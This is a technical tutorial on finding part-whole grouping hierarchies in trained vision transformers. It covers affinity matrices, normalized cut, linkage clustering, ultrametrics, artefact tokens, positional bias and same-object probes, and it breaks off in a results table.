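# How to read the levels of grouping that a trained vision model has learned

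## What counts as a group, a level and a hierarchy in a vision model

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers, called representations, which other programs can use to name the image's contents, find similar images or outline objects. People describe a scene in nested pieces, with a handle belonging to a mug and the mug belonging to a scene that includes a table. Training seldom supplies such a description, but trained models appear to learn some of it. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) took a model trained on unlabeled photographs and mapped which areas of a new photograph contributed most to the model's summary of it. These areas followed the outlines of objects.

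That finding is about separating a foreground from its background. Whether such a model also separates a mug's handle from the rest of the mug, and represents the handle as part of the mug, depends on how we define a group and a level.

### From pixels to patch embeddings

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts a network design from language processing to images. The network first cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ non-overlapping square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. A common setting is a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches, which gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned linear map then converts each patch's pixel values into a vector of $D$ numbers (768 in the "Base" size of the model, 1,024 in the "Large"), and the network adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's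 place in the grid. Before training, these position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn this from data. The network also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence of patch vectors. The class token corresponds to no patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

Each layer updates all the vectors in two steps. With $z_\ell$ for the full set of vectors after layer $\ell$,

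$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN rescales each vector. MSA, or self-attention, adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors in the image, using weights it computes separately for each image. MLP is a small network that processes each vector on its own. From the first layer on, attention can connect any two patches, whereas a convolutional network, the older design, combines neighbouring positions at each layer.

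Dosovitskiy and colleagues use "patch embedding" only for a patch's vector at the input to the network. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, use it for a patch's vector at any layer. The wider sense is the useful one for studying what happens between input and output.

The number of patch embeddings is the same after every layer (196 for an image cut into 196 patches), and no layer merges the embeddings of a handle into a single unit that somebody could find and label "handle". Li and colleagues conclude that, since the patch is the smallest unit the model represents, any grouping of patches into objects has to arise through relations between them. A single embedding could carry a code for the object it lies on, but the code marks out a group only if other patches carry the same code, which is again a relation.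 *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) similarly holds that part structure is latent in the features of standard models but that these models never gather patches into regions, and it proposes a modified architecture with extra vectors to do the gathering.

The simplest relation between two patches is the similarity of their embeddings, usually the cosine of the angle between them. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches. The table of their similarities is called the affinity matrix, or the Gram matrix when its entries are inner products or cosines. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, show one for a photograph with several objects. Its bright blocks are clusters of patches with similar embeddings, and they correspond to the objects.

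This table is a different thing from the embeddings themselves. Rotate all the embeddings by the same amount in their $D$-dimensional space and every one of them changes, while every inner product stays as it was. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, made practical use of the difference. During long training runs their model kept improving at classifying images, but its similarity maps grew noisy, with irrelevant patches scoring high against a chosen one, and its performance at marking out regions fell after about 200,000 training steps. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the penalty

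$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the rows of $X_S$ are the current patch embeddings, scaled to length one, and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier version of the same model. The penalty holds the similarities in place and leaves the individual embeddings free to move. It repaired the similarity maps, so the information about grouping can decay, and recover, somewhat independently of how well the model classifies.

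Cosine similarity of embeddings is only one possible relation between patches. For attention, each layer derives three more vectors from every embedding: a query, a key and a value. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared patches by each of the three and found that each gives different, complementary information about the objects. The grouping found in a model therefore depends on the layer and the relation chosen.

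### Groups, partitions and levels

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a mug standing on a table, 6 of the 196 patches might show the mug's handle, 34 its body and the other 156 the table. A *group* is any set of patches. It need not form one connected area. If a spoon leaning across the mug cut the visible body in two, the two pieces could still make one group. A *partition* divides the image into groups so that every patch is in exactly one. The handle, body and table make a partition with three groups, and merging the handle and body into a single mug group gives a partition with two.

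Two partitions are *nested* when each group of the finer one lies wholly inside a single group of the coarser one. In terms of pairs, whenever the finer partition puts two patches together, the coarser one does so too. The mug picture allows a nested series of four partitions:

- 196 single patches
- handle, body, table
- mug, table
- the whole scene

Each partition in such a series is a *level*, and its granularity is how fine or coarse it is. A partition is a level only in relation to the others in the series. The patch grid limits the detail any level can capture. A patch on the rim contains part of the mug and part of the table but must be assigned to one of them, and a handle five pixels thick never fills a patch.

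An affinity matrix holds degrees of similarity, which don't by themselves divide the patches into a partition. Suppose two patches count as grouped whenever their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. A patch on a mug's handle might score 0.8 with a patch on its body, and that body patch might score 0.75 with a patch of table in the mug's shadow, while the handle patch scores only 0.3 with the table patch. In a partition, grouping the handle with the body and the body with the table would put all three patches in one group, but the handle and table patches fall below the threshold. Resolving such conflicts takes a further rule that the matrix doesn't supply.

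A *read-out* is any procedure, trained or not, that turns the internal representations of a frozen model into an explicit statement, here a set of groups. A model is frozen if its weights stay unchanged while it is being studied. A clustering algorithm that merges similar patches step by step is an untrained read-out. A probe, a small classifier that takes the embeddings of two patches and predicts whether the patches lie on the same object, is a trained one.

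### Groupings that do not nest

The assumption that groups nest can fail. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks might form objects, give the example of a page of text, which divides into both lines and sentences. A sentence often begins halfway along one line and ends halfway along another. Both partitions are correct, but neither is nested in the other, so no tree can contain both. The mug could pose the same problem if a blue stripe ran round the body and across the handle. Grouping by colour would join a piece of the handle to a piece of the body, and grouping by parts would separate them.

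The survey treats partitions that cut across each other as rare among part-whole decompositions. It considers an object good if its parts can be predicted from each other and it depends little on its surroundings. For example, a viewer can fill in the hidden half of a balloon from the visible half, but couldn't guess from the surrounding forest that a completely hidden balloon exists. When two partitions cut across each other, their groups cross the boundaries of such objects and are less coherent, so a single hierarchy tends to work better. This argument concerns which groupings would be useful and doesn't measure how often real images break the rule. The survey itself mentions an exception, a plain pattern of tiles that people readily see as rows or as columns.

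Its other example, a stack of chairs, is easier to represent because its groupings all fit in one tree. Someone moving the stack treats it as one thing, someone counting chairs splits it into chairs, and someone repairing a chair splits that chair into parts. Rows and columns don't fit in one tree, so a read-out that can only output a tree will return at most one of them, with no trace of the other.

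### Layers, parts and categories

"Hierarchy" has three meanings in work on vision models, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The order of a network's layers is often called a *feature hierarchy*, because early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and later layers to more complex ones. Greff and colleagues distinguish this ordering of computations from a *part-whole hierarchy*, in which the parts are themselves objects, linked by the relation "is part of". Their example is a house that consists of a roof and walls, which may in turn consist of windows and a door. A network might have a late unit that responds strongly to handles without encoding which handle belongs to which of two mugs. Conversely, a read-out may recover several levels from the embeddings of one layer. So a later layer is not by definition a higher level. Coarser groups may be clearer in the later layers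 of some models, but that has to be measured.

A *category hierarchy* groups kinds across images. For example, a mug is a drinking vessel, and a drinking vessel is a piece of tableware. Like a part-whole hierarchy, it nests small groups inside larger ones, but its members are whole images or objects from many images rather than regions of one image. To prepare training data for DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues clustered about 17 billion photographs by the similarity of their embeddings, at five nested levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones.

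A part-whole hierarchy and a category hierarchy can group the same patch differently. As *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* observes, parts recur across categories, and a bicycle tyre is much like a car tyre. The part-whole hierarchy groups the bicycle's tyre with its frame, while a category hierarchy groups it with the car's tyre. High similarity between two embeddings may reflect either relation. This ambiguity can also occur within a single image. If there are two mugs on a table, a read-out that joins the patches of both has grouped them by category, when the aim was to find two separate objects.

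### Training without region labels

Most of the models in this field come from one of four kinds of training.

*Supervised classification* pairs each image with a category label and adjusts the model's weights until the summary vector predicts the label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to train the original vision transformer.

*Image-text matching* is the task of working out which text in a batch goes with which image. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on this task, using 400 million images with accompanying text.

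*Masked reconstruction* hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides about 75% of the patches when training its model, MAE, because a network can predict an isolated missing patch from its neighbours using little information about parts or objects.

The DINO models are trained by *self-distillation*. In the original DINO (Caron and colleagues), a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a patch-level task, in which some patches are masked in the student's input and the student must match the teacher's output at those positions. DINOv3 adds Gram anchoring and scales the model up to 6.7 billion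 parameters.

None of these methods supplies region labels, so nobody outlines the handle or records which pixels belong to the mug. However, Siméoni and colleagues point out that two other widely used encoders, AM-RADIO and a spatial version of the Perception Encoder, learned in part by imitating a segmentation model whose own training relied on human mask annotations. Good object groups in those encoders could therefore come indirectly from human annotation. Human choices also affect the methods without region labels. A caption may mention a handle, and Oquab and colleagues assembled their 142 million images by retrieving web pictures that resembled those in curated collections such as ImageNet. The absence of region labels makes it interesting to find groups in these models, but their training still reflects human ideas about objects.

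### What the read-out and the annotator contribute

A read-out always returns a result, so a clustering algorithm given 196 vectors of random numbers will still produce a complete tree, with small groups inside larger ones. The tree from the mug picture may look far more sensible, but the fact that it is a tree is not evidence about the model.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, shows how a read-out can impose structure of its own. It finds parts in frozen self-supervised features by assigning patches to a fixed number of coarse parts, and it divides each coarse part's share only among that part's own sub-parts. Other terms in its training objective reward the presence of every part and a balanced split among the sub-parts. The sub-parts therefore lie inside their parents in every image, whatever the features contain. This design is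 sensible for comparing the same part across images, which is the method's purpose. The borders between parts may depend a good deal on the frozen features, but the method itself fixes the nesting and the number of levels.

The groups that a trained read-out finds also depend on how annotators labelled its training data. Adeli and colleagues trained a small network on roughly 30,000 pairs of points, each labelled "same object" or "different objects" from the human-drawn outlines in COCO, a public collection of photographs. If the annotators had outlined handles separately from mugs, many of those labels would have changed, and a read-out might have learned the new labels from the same embeddings. The grouping can also come partly from the photograph itself. A white mug can be separated from a dark table by brightness alone, so a read-out given raw pixels instead of a trained model's embeddings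 could return the same two groups.

To credit a model with the levels "handle", "mug" and "scene", one has to show that the groups come from what the model learned, not from the read-out or the annotator. There is no set of correct answers to check the groups against. Greff and colleagues note that philosophy, linguistics and psychology have long debated what an object is without agreeing on a definition, and outlines drawn by people record only one of several reasonable ways to divide an image.

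## Building a tree of groups from patch similarities

An affinity matrix doesn't specify how to group patches, so a clustering algorithm has to form the groups. Some algorithms start with the whole image and repeatedly split it, while others start with single patches and merge them. Both produce a tree of nested groups. The two approaches agree when the similarities are clean, but when they are noisy, a single pair of patches with an unusual similarity can determine whether an object such as a mug gets its own group in the tree.

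### From embeddings to an affinity matrix

With the patch embeddings, scaled to length one, as the rows of a matrix $X$, the affinity matrix of cosines is

$$S = XX^{\top}, \qquad S_{ij} = \cos(x_i, x_j).$$

Many algorithms expect dissimilarities, which are small for patches that belong together. The usual conversion is $d(i,j) = 1 - S_{ij}$.

An invented example with six patches makes the later steps easy to check. Two patches come from a mug's handle (H1, H2), two from its body (B1, B2) and two from the table (T1, T2). Their dissimilarities are:

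| | H1 | H2 | B1 | B2 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| H2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| T1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.12 |
| T2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0 |

H2 and B1 are 0.30 apart because they sit where the handle meets the body. B2 and T1 belong to different objects but are only 0.35 apart, because B2 is at the bottom of the mug and T1 is in the shadow just below it. Real affinity matrices contain many such pairs of patches along the borders between objects.

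### Splitting the image with normalized cut

Splitting an image into the two sets $A$ and $B$ with the least total similarity between them, $C(A,B)=\sum_{i\in A,\,j\in B}S_{ij}$, can isolate a single patch, because a lone patch has few links to the rest. In the six-patch example, separating the mug from the table cuts a total similarity of 2.35, but separating T2 from everything else cuts only 1.88, so the rule wrongly prefers to isolate T2.

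Normalized cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000, corrects for this by dividing the cut by each side's total similarity to the whole set of patches $V$:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)}+\frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)} .$$

All of T2's links cross the cut that isolates it, so its first term is 1 and its score is 1.14. The mug-table split scores 0.79, the lowest of the 31 possible two-way splits, and the split between the handle and everything else scores 0.98. (These figures leave out each patch's similarity to itself.)

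With 196 patches there are far too many splits to try. The standard shortcut gives each patch $i$ a real number $y_i$ instead of a side, and then looks for numbers that differ as little as possible between similar patches. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of each patch's total similarity, the problem becomes

$$\min_{y}\ \frac{y^{\top}(D-S)\,y}{y^{\top}D\,y}, \qquad y^{\top}(D-S)\,y=\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 .$$

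Giving every patch the same number makes the sum zero but does not separate the patches, so the problem includes the constraint $y^{\top}D\mathbf{1}=0$ to rule this out. The solution is the eigenvector of $(D-S)y=\lambda Dy$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue. Thresholding its entries divides the patches into the two groups.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) applied this to DINO in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*. Their method, TokenCut, compares the patches' key vectors from the last layer and splits the image at the mean entry of the eigenvector. It takes the side with the most extreme entry as the foreground and draws a box around the largest connected piece of it. On the VOC07 photographs, the box matched an annotated object in 68.8% of images, compared with 45.8% for a method that relied on the class token's attention map. The relations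 among patches therefore captured object outlines more cleanly than that attention map did.

Reading out levels requires keeping the degrees of similarity between patches. TokenCut looks for only one object, so it doesn't need levels, and it replaces every cosine of 0.2 or more with 1 and the rest with nearly 0. That threshold suits DINO's keys, but on the six patches it would set all 15 similarities to 1 and erase the difference between handle, body and table.

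Repeating the split inside each group gives a tree from the top down. In the example, the second cut divides the mug into handle and body. *H2G* (Ko, Lee and Kim, 2026) builds trees this way, splitting by the sign of the eigenvector, to supervise a model of three-dimensional scenes. One tree places a whole bear above its head and body, and another groups a sheep's four separate legs together. However, the smallest regions and the outermost groups in these trees come from masks proposed by SAM, a segmentation model trained on mask annotations, so DINO's similarities determine only the order of grouping in between.

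### Merging patches with linkage

Agglomerative clustering works from the bottom up. Each patch starts as its own group, and at every step the algorithm merges the two least dissimilar groups until one remains. It needs a *linkage*, a rule that defines the dissimilarity between two groups from the dissimilarities between their members. Three common rules are

$$d_{\text{single}}(A,B)=\min_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b),\qquad d_{\text{complete}}(A,B)=\max_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b),\qquad d_{\text{average}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A,\,b\in B} d(a,b).$$

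All three linkage methods first join the handle patches at 0.10, the table patches at 0.12 and the body patches at 0.15. Single linkage then forms the mug at 0.30, the smallest handle-body value, and adds the table at 0.35. Average linkage forms the mug at $(0.30+3\times0.40)/4=0.375$ and adds the table at about 0.71, the mean of the eight mug-table values. Both produce the same groups, but average linkage leaves a far wider gap between the values at which the mug and the whole scene form.

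Suppose the shadow deepens and the dissimilarity between B2 and T1 falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Single linkage then joins the body to the table at 0.25, before the handle joins at 0.30, so no group in the tree consists of just the mug. Average linkage still forms the mug at 0.375, because the mean body-table dissimilarity only drops from about 0.61 to 0.59. Normalized cut also keeps the mug as a group.

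This failure of single linkage, known as chaining, is serious for images because neighbouring patches on opposite sides of a border often resemble each other. Yet single linkage has the strongest theoretical justification. Carlsson, Mémoli and colleagues (2016) show in *Hierarchical Clustering of Asymmetric Networks* that, for symmetric dissimilarities, it is the only method that satisfies two modest requirements. Two isolated points must merge at their own dissimilarity, and reducing dissimilarities must never make any two points merge later. Average linkage breaks the second requirement. If the dissimilarity between B2 and T1 falls to 0.05, average linkage merges those two patches first, and B1 and B2, which used to merge at 0.15, do not merge until about 0.62. Average linkage therefore tolerates a moderately misleading pair better than single linkage does, but a bad enough pair still makes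 it group patches wrongly.

In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) used agglomerative clustering on the patches of a frozen DINOv3 model. Their task is to find something in a new image that has been outlined in one example image, such as a dog or a dog's ear. In a simplified version of the method that had to answer with a single cluster, they varied the similarity at which merging stopped. They scored answers by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

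| Similarity at which merging stops | Whole objects (COCO), mean IoU | Parts (PASCAL-Part), mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coarser clusters) | 50.6% | 31.1% |
| 0.6 (finer clusters) | 42.8% | 36.2% |

The coarser clusters fit objects better and the finer ones fit parts better, as they would in a tree with parts below objects. The evidence is modest, because annotators defined the parts and objects and the figures are averages over many images. A threshold that isolates a handle in one photograph may leave it attached to the mug in the next. Cuttano and colleagues scored higher on objects (57.6%) by merging the finer clusters again with help from the outlined example. So the small clusters appear to be more reliable than the tree's merges above them, though the example also supplied information that was not used to build the tree.

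UnSAM, a segmentation model that learns without human masks, also relies on bottom-up merging to make its training labels.

### Why a dendrogram and an ultrametric are the same thing

A *dendrogram* records the merges as a tree, with each merge drawn at the dissimilarity where it happened. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a partition. In the example, average linkage gives handle, body and table at a cut of 0.2, and mug and table at 0.5. Carlsson and colleagues formally define a dendrogram as a family of partitions, one for each height. The family starts with every point alone and ends with all points together, and points that have joined never separate.

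The tree contains a new dissimilarity for every pair of patches, $u(x,y)$, the height at which $x$ and $y$ first share a group. Under average linkage $u$ is 0.375 for every handle-body pair and about 0.71 for every mug-table pair. These heights obey a stricter version of the triangle inequality. A dissimilarity is an *ultrametric* if it is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and satisfies

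$$d(x,y)\le\max\bigl(d(x,z),\,d(z,y)\bigr)$$

for any three points.

A dendrogram always gives an ultrametric. For any three patches $x$, $y$ and $z$, let $h$ be the larger of $u(x,z)$ and $u(z,y)$. Merged groups never separate higher up, so at height $h$ both $x$ and $y$ are in the same group as $z$. They are therefore in the same group as each other, and $u(x,y)$ cannot exceed $h$.

Conversely, an ultrametric $u$ defines a tree of groups. At each height $h$, patches $x$ and $y$ are in the same group when $u(x,y)\le h$. If $x$ is grouped with $z$ and $z$ with $y$, the ultrametric inequality guarantees that $x$ is grouped with $y$, so the groups form a partition. This rules out the conflicts that a plain threshold on cosines can produce. Raising $h$ can only add pairs, so the partitions nest. Converting a tree to an ultrametric and back returns the original tree, so the two carry the same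 information.

Raw patch dissimilarities rarely satisfy this condition. In the example, H1 and T1 are 0.80 apart, although H1 is only 0.40 from B2 and B2 is only 0.35 from T1. Any tree has to change some of these numbers. Single linkage sets $u(x,y)$ by finding the largest step in each chain of patches from $x$ to $y$ and taking the smallest of these, which lowers the 0.80 to 0.35. Average linkage lowers the 0.80 and raises the 0.35 until both are about 0.71.

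### Measuring how well the tree fits

The *cophenetic correlation* measures how well the tree's heights reproduce the original dissimilarities. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two, taken over all pairs of patches:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(u_{ij}-\bar u)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\ \sum_{i<j}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}} .$$

The measure is about 0.84 for single linkage and 0.91 for average linkage in the unaltered example. After the shadow deepens, it falls to about 0.67 and 0.87, so it does reflect the loss of the mug.

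The cophenetic correlation is much less informative about any particular level. Suppose a tree for the unaltered example merges the four mug patches all at once, at their mean dissimilarity of 0.29, and joins the table at 0.71 as before. This tree has no separate groups for the handle and body, yet its cophenetic correlation is about 0.86, higher than that of the full single-linkage tree. Most of the 15 pairs contain one mug patch and one table patch, so the correlation mainly reflects how well the tree separates the mug from the table. The imbalance would be worse in a photograph with a large background, where a tree with meaningless parts could still have a high correlation.

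Dasgupta (2016) proposed a different score for a tree. Each pair's similarity is multiplied by the number of patches in the smallest group that contains both, and the results are added up. Lower scores are better, because similar patches should meet in small groups. With the deepened shadow, the tree that keeps the mug scores 29.96 and the single-linkage tree scores 31.66, so the tree that keeps the mug is better on this score too. In *Hierarchical Clustering*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and colleagues (2017) extended Dasgupta's idea to a general theory of such scores. They found that average linkage comes within a factor of two of the best possible tree on a version of the score for dissimilarities, while other common heuristics can do far worse. They also showed that the common linkage methods all recover the underlying hierarchy when the data has a perfect one, but real similarities are imperfect,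 so the choice of method matters.

### Trees for data that have no hierarchy

Agglomerative clustering returns a complete tree even for random vectors. For 196 patches, that tree contains 196 nested partitions, most of which are meaningless. In the six-patch example, there is a stage between 0.12 and 0.15 where the handle and the table are groups but the body is not, only because the two body patches are slightly less alike. Three identical mugs would cause a similar problem, because a binary tree has to join two of them before adding the third, and small differences in lighting would decide which two.

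Dasgupta's cost doesn't reveal this. When all similarities are equal, every binary tree has the same cost, as Cohen-Addad and colleagues stress. For six patches with every similarity set to 1, that cost is 70. A *star tree*, which attaches all six patches directly to the root and so has no intermediate groups, has a cost of 90. The star tree describes such data accurately, but it scores worse than every binary tree, even though the binary trees contain groups that aren't in the data.

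Running a flat method several times with different numbers of clusters does not guarantee a tree either. The k-means algorithm divides points into $k$ clusters, with $k$ fixed in advance, and assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. For example, six patches of a wall that darkens in equal steps might have embeddings evenly spaced along a line. With $k=2$ the best clusters are patches 1–3 and 4–6, and with $k=3$ they are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The cluster 3–4 contains one patch from each of the two larger clusters, so the finer partition does not nest in the coarser one. Calling the two results "parts" and "objects" would be a mistake even if each looked reasonable on its own.

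Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics*, offer a way to remove unsupported groups. They call a group $G$ *valid* if each member is closer to every other member than to anything outside:

$$d(x,y)<d(x,z)\quad\text{for all } x,y\in G \text{ and } z\notin G .$$

Two valid groups can never partly overlap. Suppose they did, with patch $a$ in both groups, $b$ only in the first and $c$ only in the second. Then $d(a,b)<d(a,c)$ and $d(a,c)<d(a,b)$ would both have to hold, which is impossible. The valid groups therefore form one tree, the *finest valid hierarchy*. To find it, the algorithm builds an ordinary linkage tree and deletes every group that fails the test. Single, complete and average linkage all lead to the same trimmed tree, so the choice among them doesn't matter. Ward's linkage, another popular rule, can miss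 valid groups. For the darkening wall, only the single patches and the whole wall are valid, so the result is a star tree.

The mug fails this severe test because B2 is 0.40 from H1, another mug patch, but only 0.35 from T1, which is outside the mug. The trimmed tree therefore attaches handle, body and table directly to the scene, with both the original and the deepened shadow. Raising the distance between B2 and T1 to 0.45 would make the mug a valid group. Because of this one pair of patches, the rule discards a level that average linkage and normalized cut both find, though it adds no false level here. In a photograph, where a mug touches the table along a whole edge, many true objects would presumably fail the test.

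The star tree is also less useful as a warning than it seems, because even pure noise will leave a few small groups in the tree. Whenever one pair of patches is strictly closer than all others, that pair satisfies the definition and survives the trimming. Similarities computed by a neural network almost never tie exactly, so there will nearly always be such a pair. Noise rarely produces a large valid group, since every extra member adds many comparisons that must all hold. Telling a real level from one produced by chance still requires a null model, a comparison case built to lack the structure in question.

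### Artefact tokens and position signals

Trimming takes the similarities as given, but some of them reflect quirks of the network more than the content of the image. For example, some patch embeddings are abnormally long, as Darcet and colleagues described in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). These patches tend to appear in the background or in areas with little detail. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that they make up about 2% of the patches in DINOv2, which would be about four in an image with 196 patches.

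*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the original tests on these tokens. The tokens mostly arise in the largest models, at patches that look much like their neighbours. Classifiers trained on them recover less of the patch's own appearance than classifiers trained on normal patches, but are better at naming the content of the whole image. This is probably because the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

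Cosine similarity ignores the length of these vectors, but their altered content still distorts the affinity matrix. A patch in the middle of a plain tabletop may no longer resemble the tabletop around it, and a clustering algorithm could separate it as a tiny object or group it with something it doesn't touch. Darcet and colleagues addressed this by retraining the model with *registers*, extra vectors that correspond to no patch and give the network somewhere else to keep such information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the few neurons that create the long vectors and editing their activity in an already trained model.

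Even with registers, a patch's embedding carries information about where the patch lies, so two neighbouring patches may have similar embeddings partly because they are neighbours. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What DINO saw*, using 100 microscope images of materials because such images have no natural top, bottom or centre. They trained linear probes to predict a patch's location from its embedding. For a DINOv2 model with registers, the probes accounted for at least 80% of the variation in location, and some of the embedding's channels varied smoothly across the grid whatever the image showed. DINOv3 and MAE had the same bias, while several models trained with labels or captions, including CLIP, had much less.

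A probe can find position in patch features even if position has little effect on their cosine similarities. Cuttano and colleagues examined the similarities directly by comparing patches from unrelated images. In DINOv3, a patch on the left of one image tended to match patches on the left of another regardless of content, especially where the second image showed plain background. The effect was weak in DINOv2. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating electron microscopes, reports the effect within single images as well. On average across 45 micrographs, DINOv3 patches near the edge resembled other patches near the edge, and central patches resembled other central patches. This pattern was stronger in later layers. A tree built from these similarities could split a picture of uniform material into a "centre" and a "border".

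The correction in *INSID3* starts by feeding the model an image of random noise. Whatever regularity remains in the resulting patch embeddings $F_0$ should come mostly from position. A singular value decomposition, $F_0=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, lists the directions along which these embeddings vary, strongest first. With the first $s$ of them as the columns of $B$, the corrected embeddings of a real image are

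$$\tilde F = F\,(I-BB^{\top}).$$

This raised the accuracy of matching points between images from 45.0% to 50.0% in the Base-size DINOv3, but by only 0.3 points in DINOv2. *DINO-KNN* (2026) has since adopted the same step for DINOv3.

Cuttano and colleagues use the corrected embeddings only to compare images. They cluster patches within an image using the original embeddings, because spatial structure helps there. This is reasonable for producing good masks, since the parts of an object usually lie close together. But it is a problem for finding out what a model has learned about objects, because nearness alone can create compact, plausible groups. One could build the tree once with each set of embeddings and treat any level that disappears after the correction as suspect. This comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the correction in *INSID3* removes 500 of the 1,024 dimensions, which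 may also contain real information about which patches belong together.

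## Probes that test whether two patches belong to the same object

Cosine similarity gives every direction in the embedding space equal weight, including the directions that carry a patch's location or colour. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which directions separate one object from another. Li and colleagues trained such probes on seven vision transformers, and later studies have reused the method to find out which cues the grouping depends on. The labels nearly always mark whole objects, so the results apply to grouping at the level of whole objects.

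### Four ways to compare two embeddings

A same-object probe takes the embeddings $x$ and $y$ of two patches from one layer and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that both lie on the same object. (Li and colleagues call the relation IsSameObject.) The order of the patches can't matter, so their probes treat $x$ and $y$ alike. They compared four kinds:

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
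| Linear | $\sigma(w^{\top}x + w^{\top}y + b)$ |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma\bigl(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b\bigr)$ |
| Quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top}Wy + b)$, with $W$ symmetric |
| Pointwise | $p^{\top}q$, with $p=\mathrm{softmax}(Vx+v)$ and $q=\mathrm{softmax}(Vy+v)$ |

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets the weights $w$, $W$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ and $v$.

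The linear probe adds a score for one patch to a score for the other. Suppose every mug patch scores $m$ and every table patch scores $t$. Two mug patches then total $2m+b$, two table patches $2t+b$, and a mixed pair $m+t+b$, which is halfway between. If the probe accepts both same-object pairs, it must also accept the mixed pair. A sum of separate scores therefore can't determine whether two patches match, whatever the model has learned. The probe can use only facts about single patches, such as the fact that a patch of sky usually belongs to a large region. This limit seems to explain why the linear probe did much worse than the quadratic one, though Li and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the model encodes the relation in quadratic form.

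The quadratic probe multiplies the two embeddings together. If $W$ were the identity matrix, $x^{\top}Wy$ would be the plain inner product, an entry in the Gram matrix. Training replaces it with a weighted version. Any symmetric $W$ has a set of perpendicular directions $u_k$ with weights $\lambda_k$, so that

$$x^{\top}Wy=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(u_k^{\top}x)(u_k^{\top}y).$$

When $\lambda_k$ is positive, two patches whose embeddings have the same sign along $u_k$ score higher, and when it is negative they score lower. The probe's scores form an affinity matrix trained to show which patches belong to the same object. Li and colleagues expected a quadratic probe to work because attention compares queries with keys through the same kind of product.

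The diagonal version can only weight the embedding's coordinates individually. For DINOv2-Large, it has 1,024 weights, while a full symmetric $W$ has 524,800. The full probe did better, which suggests that the information about objects lies in combinations of coordinates rather than in a few dedicated ones. However, having about 500 times as many weights also gives the full probe an advantage.

A pointwise probe assigns each patch to a category and then checks whether the categories match. If the categories are object classes, it can't distinguish two mugs. The quadratic probe performed better than this one, which is evidence against the idea that the embeddings distinguish only kinds of thing. It also performed better than a pointwise probe that assigned patches to numbered objects. Li and colleagues explain that forcing a patch into one discrete category discards information. The numbering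 is also hard to learn because it is arbitrary, and nothing about a mug makes it object 3 rather than object 4. Individual patches may still contain a code for their object. The quadratic probe itself computes a short code from each patch (the numbers $u_k^{\top}x$) and then compares the codes.

### Accuracy in seven models

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer, using ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which annotators outlined the objects and some of their parts. Each image had 1,369 patches, and each round of training used a random 64 of them. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

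| Model | Depth of the peak (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
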